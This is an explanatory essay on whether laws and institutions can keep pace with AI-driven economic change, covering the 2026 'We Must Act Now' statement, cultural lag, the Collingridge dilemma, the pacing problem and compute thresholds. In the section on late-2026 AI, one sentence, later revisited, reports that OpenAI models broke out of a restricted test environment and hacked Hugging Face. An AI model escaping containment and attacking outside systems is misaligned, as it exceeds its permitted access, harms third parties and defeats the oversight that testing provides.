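# Is anyone in charge of AI-driven economic change, and can institutions adapt to it?

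## What is claimed, and by whom?

Many economists, officials and technologists believe that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing the economy faster than laws, firms and customs can adjust, and that nobody directs the change. On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers made part of this argument in a short public statement, "We Must Act Now". Its organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates.

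The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal. The signatories say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people. To explain the urgency, Korinek wrote in a comment published with the statement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

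Within the week the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, with signatories ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Axios attributed this breadth to "tight and vague" wording, which seems fair, since the text qualifies every forecast with "may" or "could" and names no law, tax or agency. The signatures are good evidence that many experts take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence that they agree on what will happen or what anyone should do. Some signatories work for AI companies. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) notes that Korinek is on leave from his university to head Anthropic's studies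 of the economics of transformative AI.

The four sentences don't address who is in charge of AI at present or the competition between the companies that build it. The call to "steer" AI assumes that somebody can. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed, went further in a separate comment, asking for collective, democratic choices instead of "letting market forces play out" (*Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, Associated Press, 2026). His complaint about control needs different evidence from a complaint about speed.

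### Three claims

The wider complaint runs together three claims:

1. The speed claim: institutions change more slowly than AI changes the economy.
2. The steering claim: no person or body steers the change.
3. The race claim: a race without a leader or rules leads to results that its participants do not want.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them, such as a legislature, a court, a regulator, a firm or a school system. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, such as that students write their own essays, which people enforce through approval and disapproval. Adaptation is a change in a law, an organisation or a norm in response to a change in technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention or its performance in tests. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as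 Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In a race, each party gains by being first and so has a reason to take less care. A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than one they could have reached by acting together.

Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from failing to modernise has become plain. Only the speed claim holds in the United States, where a single federal agency runs the system and has no competitors. For the English language, only the steering claim holds. *Self-Regulation and Human Progress*, a book in defence of order without rulers, treats language as the clearest example of a social process that regulates itself.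 Nobody steers English, yet its speakers find a word for a new thing almost as soon as they need one, and they are not competing in ways that damage the language.

The race claim is conditional, so applying it to AI requires showing that AI development really is a race with no leader and no rules. Similarly, if fishing crews compete for an open stock, they will empty it and all lose. That statement remains true when an authority sets the catch and revises it every season, but it doesn't apply to that fishery, because somebody is in charge and the rules keep up.

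All three may be true of AI at once, but a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, passing laws faster would not stop two countries from competing, and a treaty that ended their competition would not retrain clerks.

### Who holds them, and who disagrees

Brynjolfsson and Korinek make the speed claim. Karen Kornbluh, a former US diplomat, restated it in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), and legal scholars make a stronger version, which they call the pacing problem. Many of the people whose job is to respond to these changes agree. A September 2026 New York Times report, reprinted by The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that the gap between policymaking and technology was one of the widest ever. Darren Jones,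 a British member of Parliament who had worked on AI policy, told the paper that governments think in years, while the technology moves in weeks or months. Such interviews show what well-placed people believe, but they do not measure the gap.

Those who make the steering claim include the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *No One Rules The World*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that coordination is too hard for anyone to be in charge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who told the New York Times that there are "no adults in this room". A former chief of staff of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also accepts the steering claim in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, but largely rejects the speed claim. The essay argues that governments move quickly when they want to. For example, they founded the International Energy Agency soon after the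 oil shocks of the 1970s and set up the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. For AI, the essay argues, there is no body with a mandate, and countries lack officials with matching powers to send to one.

Young (2025) states the race claim formally in *Who's Driving?*, comparing AI development to a car whose passengers fight over the wheel and crash before they arrive anywhere. On this view, the struggle for control does the damage regardless of who would have won it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes an everyday version of the claim in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), pointing to companies that will not regulate themselves and to China, which shows no sign of pausing. European Commission officials raised the same worry in September 2026, when they asked whether Europe would only lose money and influence by adopting stricter rules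 if other countries did not follow.

The best-known dissenters think that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have defended it since. Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable, and he published the talk as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities advance quickly, because products, habits, organisations and laws all have to change before a capability matters. They add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This complicates the speed claim, because if slow institutions are among the things that hold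 AI back, their slowness partly protects them from disruption. For example, AI will not yet have transformed a court system that cannot reorganise around it.

A different group argues that some people are in charge, but too few. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), Ben Rhodes, a former White House adviser to President Obama, describes a circle of excuses. The heads of the labs say that only government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both cite the race with China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion, since the heads of the labs run their own companies and a president could regulate them. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards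 and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Identifiable people made these choices, but it is less clear whether their choices together steer the industry, because an executive who can set the pace of one company does not set it for the others.

Others accept that nobody is steering and don't see that as a problem. *Self-Regulation and Human Progress* argues that political regulation becomes less adequate as societies grow more complex, so self-regulation becomes more necessary. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made much the same argument in response to the statement "We Must Act Now". He was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and he held that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, defended it by arguing that AI already has a direction.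 He thinks the labs' pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, is in effect a plan to push people out of meaningful jobs. Both men have a point, but the analogy with language is weaker than its defenders need it to be. A bad new word does little harm and disappears when speakers stop using it. Self-regulation works best where mistakes show early and fall on those who make them, and it is an open question how much of AI is like that.

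### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most advanced AI systems are now agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Mint's November column *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts in which it claims to solve 377 open questions in mathematics. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Kornbluh reports that METR has found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the research. Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind those of the leading American labs. Ordinary businesses are far behind this frontier. The *Data-centre slowdown* columnist was still waiting for his bank to produce a chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. Mint's *AI jobocalypse* summarises a US Census Bureau survey, which found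 that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI in any business function, compared with only 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the speed claim means comparing how long AI takes to change some part of the economy with how long the matching law, training scheme or custom takes to arrive. The claim gains support when AI reaches a trade and harms people before the response comes, and more support if that delay grows from one case to the next. It loses support if AI spreads slowly enough to give institutions years to prepare, or if existing law already covers the new case. A higher test score supports neither side, since a capability that nobody uses has not yet changed the economy. At least one case is an exception to that rule. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, although Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when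 people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

Early evidence on the speed of AI-driven change is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, but it did find a 19% employment gap among young workers that it links to AI. These findings can support the claim that change is fast for school-leavers and graduates and count against it for everyone else. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI and found that they disagree most about the jobs people think are most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Measures of what AI could do in a job were higher than measures of what workers use it for, and only the measures of use bear on how AI is spreading.

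The claim that nobody is steering would be weakened by evidence of an actor whose decisions change the overall course of development, not just that actor's own share of it. By late September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for slower development of the most advanced models. If development continues at the same pace anyway, the claim looks stronger, provided that the three leaders meant what they said. Rhodes would answer that they never tried. The US government's conduct counts against the claim. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a column in the Hindustan Times, says the government has reviewed proposed releases since June 2026 and has been heavy-handed with two Anthropic models. Holding back a model shows that development can be restrained, but evidence of steering would also have to show that the government or somebody else decides what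 companies build and which jobs it replaces.

The race claim has the most demanding test, because a coordination failure requires that the racers themselves would prefer another outcome they could reach. Labs would fit that description if they offered to slow down when their rivals did, but meanwhile cut short their safety tests to keep up. Bremmer mentions an appeal in which more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to slow development. This fits too, since people caught in a race they dislike have good reason to ask an outsider for a rule. If the companies are content with the race and the public bears the harm, the harm is still real, but the racers have not failed to coordinate, and an agreement among them would be the wrong remedy. Voluntary restraint would also count against the claim. The Hindustan Times columnist thinks the labs already pace themselves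 for fear of lawsuits. *Data-centre slowdown* questions whether the race has much of a prize, since the lead changes hands regularly and a winner might stay ahead for only a month or two. A small prize should make restraint easier, but labs act on the prize they expect, and many of them expect the first fully self-improving model to put its owner permanently ahead.

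## Why would institutions fall behind technology?

The belief that institutions fall behind technology is much older than AI. Its best-known versions give different reasons for the delay, and the difference matters because a faster legislature would remove only some of these causes.

### Cultural lag

The term "cultural lag" comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn. In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) called a society's houses, machines, factories and goods its material culture. People manage these through customs, laws and forms of government, which he called the adaptive culture. When material conditions change, the adaptive culture has to change too, but it usually does so late. Cultural lag is this delay, during which people live under rules that suited the old conditions better. American settlers, for example, had good reason to clear forests freely while trees were plentiful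 and people were few. Their descendants kept doing so until a conservation movement began in about 1904, at least 25 years after Ogburn thought it should have started.

Ogburn expected such lags to multiply because each invention adds to the stock from which people make further inventions, so material culture grows faster and faster. Religion and family life do not seem to build on themselves in this way, and he thought government did so only to some extent. If machines change at a rising speed and laws do not, the lags accumulate. He thought a society might eventually clear many of them at once, in a revolution.

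His test case was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old common law of negligence, an injured person could claim damages from whoever was at fault. This worked well enough while people used hand tools and accidents at work were few. Then railways and factories spread, injuries became common, and from about 1840 American courts allowed employers three defences. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker had caused it.

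The eventual answer was workmen's compensation, a system that pays injured workers according to the injury, without a lawsuit to establish fault. To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date both the need for this system and its arrival. The arrival was easy to date, and he settled on about 1915. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 22 states had one by 1915 and 42 of the 48 did by January 1922.

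Ogburn had to rely more on guesswork to date the need for compensation laws, because no statistics of early industrial accidents existed. He took the roughly 3.5 million men and boys whom the census recorded in manufacturing, mining, trade and transport in 1870, and applied the 1913 death rate of about one per thousand workers a year. At that rate, about 3,500 of them would have died at work in 1870, and about 100,000 would have suffered injuries that disabled them for at least four weeks. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, which makes the lag about half a century. Some states had weakened employers' legal defences in the meantime, but not by enough. In 44% of 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, the victim received nothing, not even medical expenses.

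Ogburn gave six general reasons for lags. First, nobody may have invented the new rule yet, although that cannot explain the American delay, because Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Second, practical obstacles can delay a change, as when most state legislatures met only every second year, often briefly. Third, the people who need a change often cannot make it, and Ogburn suspected that a society made up entirely of industrial workers would have acted much sooner. Fourth, some institutions are further removed from the machinery than others, so companies reorganise before city governments do. Fifth, a custom that fails in one place may still work elsewhere. Free exploitation, for example, still worked in business after it had begun to ruin the forests. Sixth, people come to see a familiar arrangement as right and put pressure on anyone who departs from it.

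The case is good evidence of a long delay, but the figure of fifty years is uncertain. It depends on a judgement about when the law ought to have changed, and Ogburn admitted that any old rule will seem to lag once somebody thinks of a better one. His dates also suggest that politics explains more of the delay than technology does. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France in the 1890s, while American workers, who faced much the same machines, waited until the 1910s. Judges caused part of that wait by striking down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

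### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, was more interested in harms that, unlike the injuries in American factories, nobody can see yet. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Once the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Later writers often call the early lack of knowledge the information problem and the later difficulty of control the power problem.

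Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later both problems were well known, but cars had become very hard to change. Technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. They also gain defenders, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use.

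If Collingridge is right, acting faster does little by itself to help lawmakers, since they may still not know what to forbid. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money. Someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for, so the advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Croy argues that the problem is less stark than this, because people can reasonably predict some effects of most technologies but not others.

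Experience since 1980 supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so a regulator can foresee the damage without knowing everything about the engine. The article attributes most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years to cases like this, although the rules usually came after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. It finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define. AI's effect on jobs has both features, since it depends heavily on how employers choose to use a tool with thousands of applications.

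The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes a similar bind for AI policy, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Nobody had the missing knowledge about the car in 1908, but AI developers already have some of what policymakers need to know about AI. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how their models performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Disclosure rules could therefore ease part of the information problem.

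### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma could arise even if technology and law changed at steady speeds. The pacing problem is the stronger claim that technology changes faster than the law and ethical oversight meant to govern it, and that the gap is growing. In an influential 2011 account, the American law professor Gary Marchant divided the problem into two parts: lawmakers write rules for a static world, and legal bodies are becoming slower.

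His leading example of a static rule concerns ozone, a component of smog. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set tiers of increasingly strict duties for states, based on how far they exceeded the existing ozone standard of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. But the Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years, and in 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it. The tiers, which were based on the old standard, no longer made sense, and years of litigation and redrafting followed.

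The Delaney Clause lasted much longer. Congress passed it in 1958 to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists thought such substances were rare, but soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule, which it did in 1996.

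Marchant argues separately that legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. A legislature can deal with only a few of the issues before it in any session, and it often takes up a subject only after a crisis or disaster. Once legislators have acted, they may not return to the subject for decades. Even when they agree that a statute is out of date, they may not agree on a replacement, so the old one stays in force. When Marchant was writing, every environmental statute in the United States was past its deadline for renewal by Congress.

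Agencies are slow to make rules because they have to produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive challenges in court. American lawyers call this "ossification", and some agencies have largely given up making new rules, though scholars disagree about how far the problem has gone. Courts are slow by design, because judges follow precedent to keep the law predictable. A single case can also take years to reach a final appeal. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 on conduct from six years earlier. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and they had to consider remedies for software that was already obsolete.

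These examples support the first part of Marchant's argument better than the claim that law and technology are in a race. In the ozone case, one rule went out of date because an agency changed another on a timetable Congress had set, rather than because technology had advanced. The Delaney Clause fell behind science, but it did damage by being too strict, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear rules that are too weak or missing. Only the Microsoft case involves an industry that changed quickly while lawyers argued.

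Marchant's evidence is also lopsided. He measures technology with growth rates, such as how quickly the number of transistors on a chip doubles, but for the law he relies mostly on anecdotes and on experts who say it is behind. He concedes that slow legal change gives people stability and avoids locking in a poor technology too early. Other legal scholars dispute that the law falls behind at all. His remedies, which include expiry dates for statutes and scheduled reviews, follow from his diagnosis that legal rules are static.

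### How far behind can a rule fall?

Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, had already drawn the contrast more crudely in 2009, saying that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. These two kinds of change have no common unit, but a simple calculation makes the comparison more concrete.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule refers to a quantity that doubles every D years, and that lawmakers revise the rule every T years. Just before each revision, the quantity will be 2^(T/D) times as large as it was when the rule last fitted. If the quantity doubles every year and lawmakers revise the rule every five years, the mismatch reaches 2^5, or 32-fold. If the quantity doubles every two years, the mismatch reaches 2^2.5, or about 5.7-fold. Revising the rule twice as often has the same effect as halving the speed of the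 technology, so revising it every two and a half years would also reduce the 32-fold mismatch to about 5.7-fold.

The calculation also shows that exponential growth alone does not widen the gap from one revision to the next, at least when the gap is a ratio. If T and D stay the same, the mismatch climbs to 32, falls to 1 when lawmakers revise the rule, and climbs to 32 again. The peaks rise only if the technology doubles more quickly or revisions become rarer. Marchant's case therefore depends on his claim that institutions are slowing, which Downes's slogan omits.

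The argument so far assumes that a rule depends on the quantity that is changing, but most rules do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow roughly 380-fold in five years, but this would not make the law of fraud outdated, because fraud is deception for gain whether the fraudster uses a letter or an AI agent. More capable agents may make fraud more common or harder to detect, but that is an enforcement problem and needs a different remedy from rewriting the law.

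### A rule tied to computing power

Some AI rules do depend on a quantity that changes over time. That quantity is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. For years, models trained with more compute tended to be more capable, so regulators used it as a rough sign of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts that developers of these models had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold.

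A fixed number like this goes out of date, as the calculation shows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that the American order covered only models trained with more compute than any existing model at the time. As developers use more compute, the same number comes to cover ordinary models. Regulators can fix that by raising the number, and the paper discussed when and how they should do so.

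Less predictably, developers found another way to improve their models. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can use more compute for those steps. A training threshold does not count this compute because it is used after training has finished. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might therefore become as powerful as models above it. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses training thresholds as its example of a rule that technical change may weaken.

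Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the quantity it measures has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. The mismatch formula cannot capture this kind of failure, which is more like that of the Delaney Clause than that of a limit nobody updated. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, probably weakens the thresholds further, because it passes on some of the stronger model's abilities with relatively little compute.

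The thresholds still have some use, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute while answering. It suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* reports that some researchers defend compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor measure of risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures.

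The episode is good evidence that AI can undermine a rule within a year or two, but weaker evidence that slow legislatures are to blame. A president set the American threshold and could have changed it without waiting for Congress. The harder problem was that its drafters had chosen a measure whose meaning was about to shift, which in Collingridge's terms is an information problem.

### Three lags in one

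Ogburn measured a single interval, from the moment a law was needed to the moment it arrived. A recent paper on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, divides the delay into parts. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, distinguishes three:

- Observational lag is the time before governments can reliably see where firms have put the machines to work and what has happened to the workers' tasks.
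- Institutional lag is the time between a confirmed sign of trouble and a real response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or a funded programme. Speeches and early consultations do not count.
- Distributive lag is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of help for the people affected.

A debate about slow legislatures is most likely to miss observational lag. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people continue to pick and pack. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics show no change, although the work, its pace and perhaps the hours are different. The standard figures on robots put the world's factories at 177 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but they do not show which tasks the robots took over or whether the robots run on general AI models.

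Institutional lag arises in this industry because the company that controls a robot's software may be far from the warehouse where workers feel the effects, and regulators who deal with one firm or one product at a time may struggle to decide who is responsible. Distributive lag arises because the technology's owners can gain early, while social protection often begins only after someone has formally lost a job. The three delays often follow one another, but not always, since a government may see a change clearly and still be slow to help.

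Liu explains how to measure each lag but does not measure any for a particular industry, and acknowledges that data on robots with general AI models are still thin. Physical machines also need capital, safety certificates and new workflows, which may give institutions more time than they have with software. The division is still useful, and it fits Ogburn's case well. In 1870 the United States had no proper count of industrial injuries, and its states then took another forty years to pass compensation laws. Even workers with a good claim under the older liability laws could wait a long time for money, and in Ohio the average delay was more than a year.

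## Does the law really fall behind?

As a general claim about law and technology, the pacing problem is an argument with four premises:

1. Technology is changing faster and faster.
2. The law is not.
3. The gap between them does harm.
4. Faster lawmaking would close the gap.

Someone could accept the first two and still doubt that speeding up a legislature would do any good, because that conclusion needs all four.

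### Which new technologies trouble the law?

Most technical progress makes no difference to the law. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives the example of electric car windows. Traffic rules written before electric windows still apply to cars that have them, and nobody has asked for new ones. When a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, it followed earlier cases about telegrams. Legal problems tend to arise when a technology lets people do something they could not do before, such as conceive a child outside the body. Bennett Moses thinks such problems are fairly rare and quite specific, and that talk of the law falling behind technology exaggerates them.

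If that is right, Marchant's growth rates measure the wrong thing. A chip with twice as many transistors does not bring twice as many legal problems. The pacing problem would worsen only if new kinds of conduct that existing rules handle badly appeared more and more often, and these are much harder to count. The best reply is that AI may produce many new kinds of conduct at once, because people can use it in almost any trade. In 2007, Bennett Moses could still treat the question of whether "intelligent" software might enter into a contract or be sued as hypothetical, but AI agents have since made it a practical question.

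### Does law only react?

In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017), the American scholar Meg Leta Jones rejects the idea that an invention arrives, disrupts society and leaves lawyers to repair the damage. Jones regards this as a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. If that were true, the same invention should strain the law in the same way wherever it appeared. Jones looked for this pattern in the histories of the printing press, the camera, the computer, the internet and the drone, and did not find it.

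Her clearest case is the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium because it saw no relevant difference between living and non-living inventions. The OncoMouse then became the first animal to receive an American patent. A public outcry led to a five-year halt on animal patents, but applicants have filed for hundreds since 1993, and a large biotechnology industry relies on them. Canada's patent law had almost the same wording, yet its Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that nobody could patent a higher animal. Jones draws on the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who uses the term "civic epistemologies" for the differences between political cultures that lead them to frame the same issue differently. The law also affected what came next, since companies had more reason to engineer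 animals in countries where they could own the result.

The example shows that a technology does not determine the legal response to it, but it is weaker evidence that the law is never late. Judges can encourage a new industry while lawmakers are slow to deal with the injuries it causes, as happened with American railways and factories in the nineteenth century. Jones accepts that it can be worthwhile to start from a technology, identify a social problem and recommend a change in the law. She adds that this method can detect a technology's effects on society, which her own approach is not well suited to finding.

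### How slow are regulators?

Researchers have measured the speed of lawmaking most carefully in American federal agencies. These agencies make many of their rules by "notice and comment": they publish a proposal, invite the public to respond and then issue a final rule. According to the ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have slowed this procedure since the mid-1970s. Marchant relied on the thesis but admitted that scholars dispute it. The legal scholar Stephen Johnson notes that academics often support it with old studies of two agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA is a favourite example because it tried for years to set standards for workplace ergonomics and ultimately failed.

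To find out whether such cases were typical, Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued between 1950 and 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more proposals and taken longer over the rest. Instead, its average yearly output rose by more than 50%. It completed nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later. The average time from proposal to final rule changed little, and the department finished most rules within a year of proposing them.

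The rise in output is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress was also asking for more rules. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed 15 to 20 rules a year in the 1960s and more than 50 a year in the 1980s, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required it to decide which species to protect. The figures show that the department could still make many rules, but not that it made all the rules people needed. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not count the rules that officials chose not to propose because they expected a fight.

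Richard Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study began measuring too late in the process and counted the wrong rules. He cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution, in which Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that the agency spent an average of about four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half turning it into a final rule. If the same ratio held at the Interior Department, a rule that took two years from proposal to completion would have taken more than seven years including preparation. Pierce also argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly those that the White House classes as economically significant, about a hundred a year. Agencies complete thousands of routine rules quickly, and these dominate any average.

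These two objections do not fit together well. If routine rules are quick, the EPA's experience with toxic air pollution is a poor guide to how long the Interior Department spent on its routine proposals. The point about high stakes is still strong, since a rule on how employers may use AI would probably be among the slow ones. But Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically measured the slow group, and most studies of it covered only one rule or a few.

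He also disputes the date, arguing that courts were already obstructing agencies before 1975 and that the Supreme Court removed some of the obstacles in 1973 and 1978. He would rather compare modern agencies with those before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed agency decisions. For instance, a steamboat safety board that Congress created in 1852 took only five years to do what was needed to reduce boiler explosions. This history supports the claim that judicial review makes agencies slow, but it weakens the claim that they keep getting slower, which the pacing problem depends on.

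Other tests mostly agree with the Interior study. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely rejected the thesis. It found signs that procedural requirements sped rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse for long-pending proposals. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) draws on survey responses from 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states. Their answers suggest that state agencies also issue many rules, though officials may describe their own agencies too favorably.

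Important American rules can take many years to make, but there is little evidence that rulemaking in general has slowed down. None of these studies measures how long a legislature takes to pass a statute.

### How lawyers make old law fit

The law can also change without a new rule, because lawyers and judges extend old ones. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, distinguish three doubts that a new technology can raise: whether an existing law applies, whether it still achieves its purpose, and which court or agency should decide. Lawyers usually respond to each by drawing an analogy with something familiar.

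Suppose a statute lets the authorities seize any wagon that carries liquor into a prohibited area, and a smuggler arrives by car. A judge who reads "wagon" strictly will let the smuggler keep the car, but one who thinks the legislature wanted to punish the transport of liquor may allow the seizure. Crootof and Ard advise asking which features matter for the law in question. Cars and wagons both have four wheels, which is relevant if the law sets standards for axles but not if it sets a speed limit.

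The US Supreme Court faced a harder choice in 2014 with Aereo, a company that rented small antennas to subscribers to record broadcast television and watch it over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which were lawful. The majority compared it to cable television and concluded that it infringed copyright. The dissenting justices thought it was more like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, so any infringement would be the customers' responsibility. The Court decided the case without waiting for Congress, which counts against the idea that the law changes only when legislatures pass statutes.

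Judges can always find an analogy, but they may choose a bad one. Each comparison in the Aereo case fit only part of the service, and each favoured a particular result. Crootof and Ard warn that companies have good reason to promote misleading analogies, as when a ride-hailing firm's lawyers describe it as just a data company. They also warn that an analogy can become entrenched, so courts need to re-examine it as the technology and its uses change.

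### Late by whose standard?

Anyone who claims that the gap between law and technology does harm must first show that the gap exists. Sociologists long ago objected that Ogburn's idea of cultural lag assumes it does, because calling a custom late presupposes a view of where it ought to be by now. In the OncoMouse case, people who think inventors should be able to patent animals will say that Canada fell behind the United States, while people who disagree will say that the United States took a wrong turn, and measuring time can't settle the matter. Pierce faces a similar problem when he asks how long is too long for an agency to make a rule. One answer he suggests still depends on judgement, that of people who know whether agencies can carry out the tasks that statutes give them.

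The claim that law falls behind technology is strongest when a law is measured against its own purpose. In 1872 California adopted a rule that a husband who lived with his wife was conclusively the father of her child unless he was impotent. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, suggests that the rule was meant to avoid speculation when paternity was hard to determine. Courts began to use blood tests as evidence of paternity in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow them until 1980, so by this standard the law was about forty years late. But the rule may also have protected marriages and children from disruption, and blood tests did not make that purpose obsolete.

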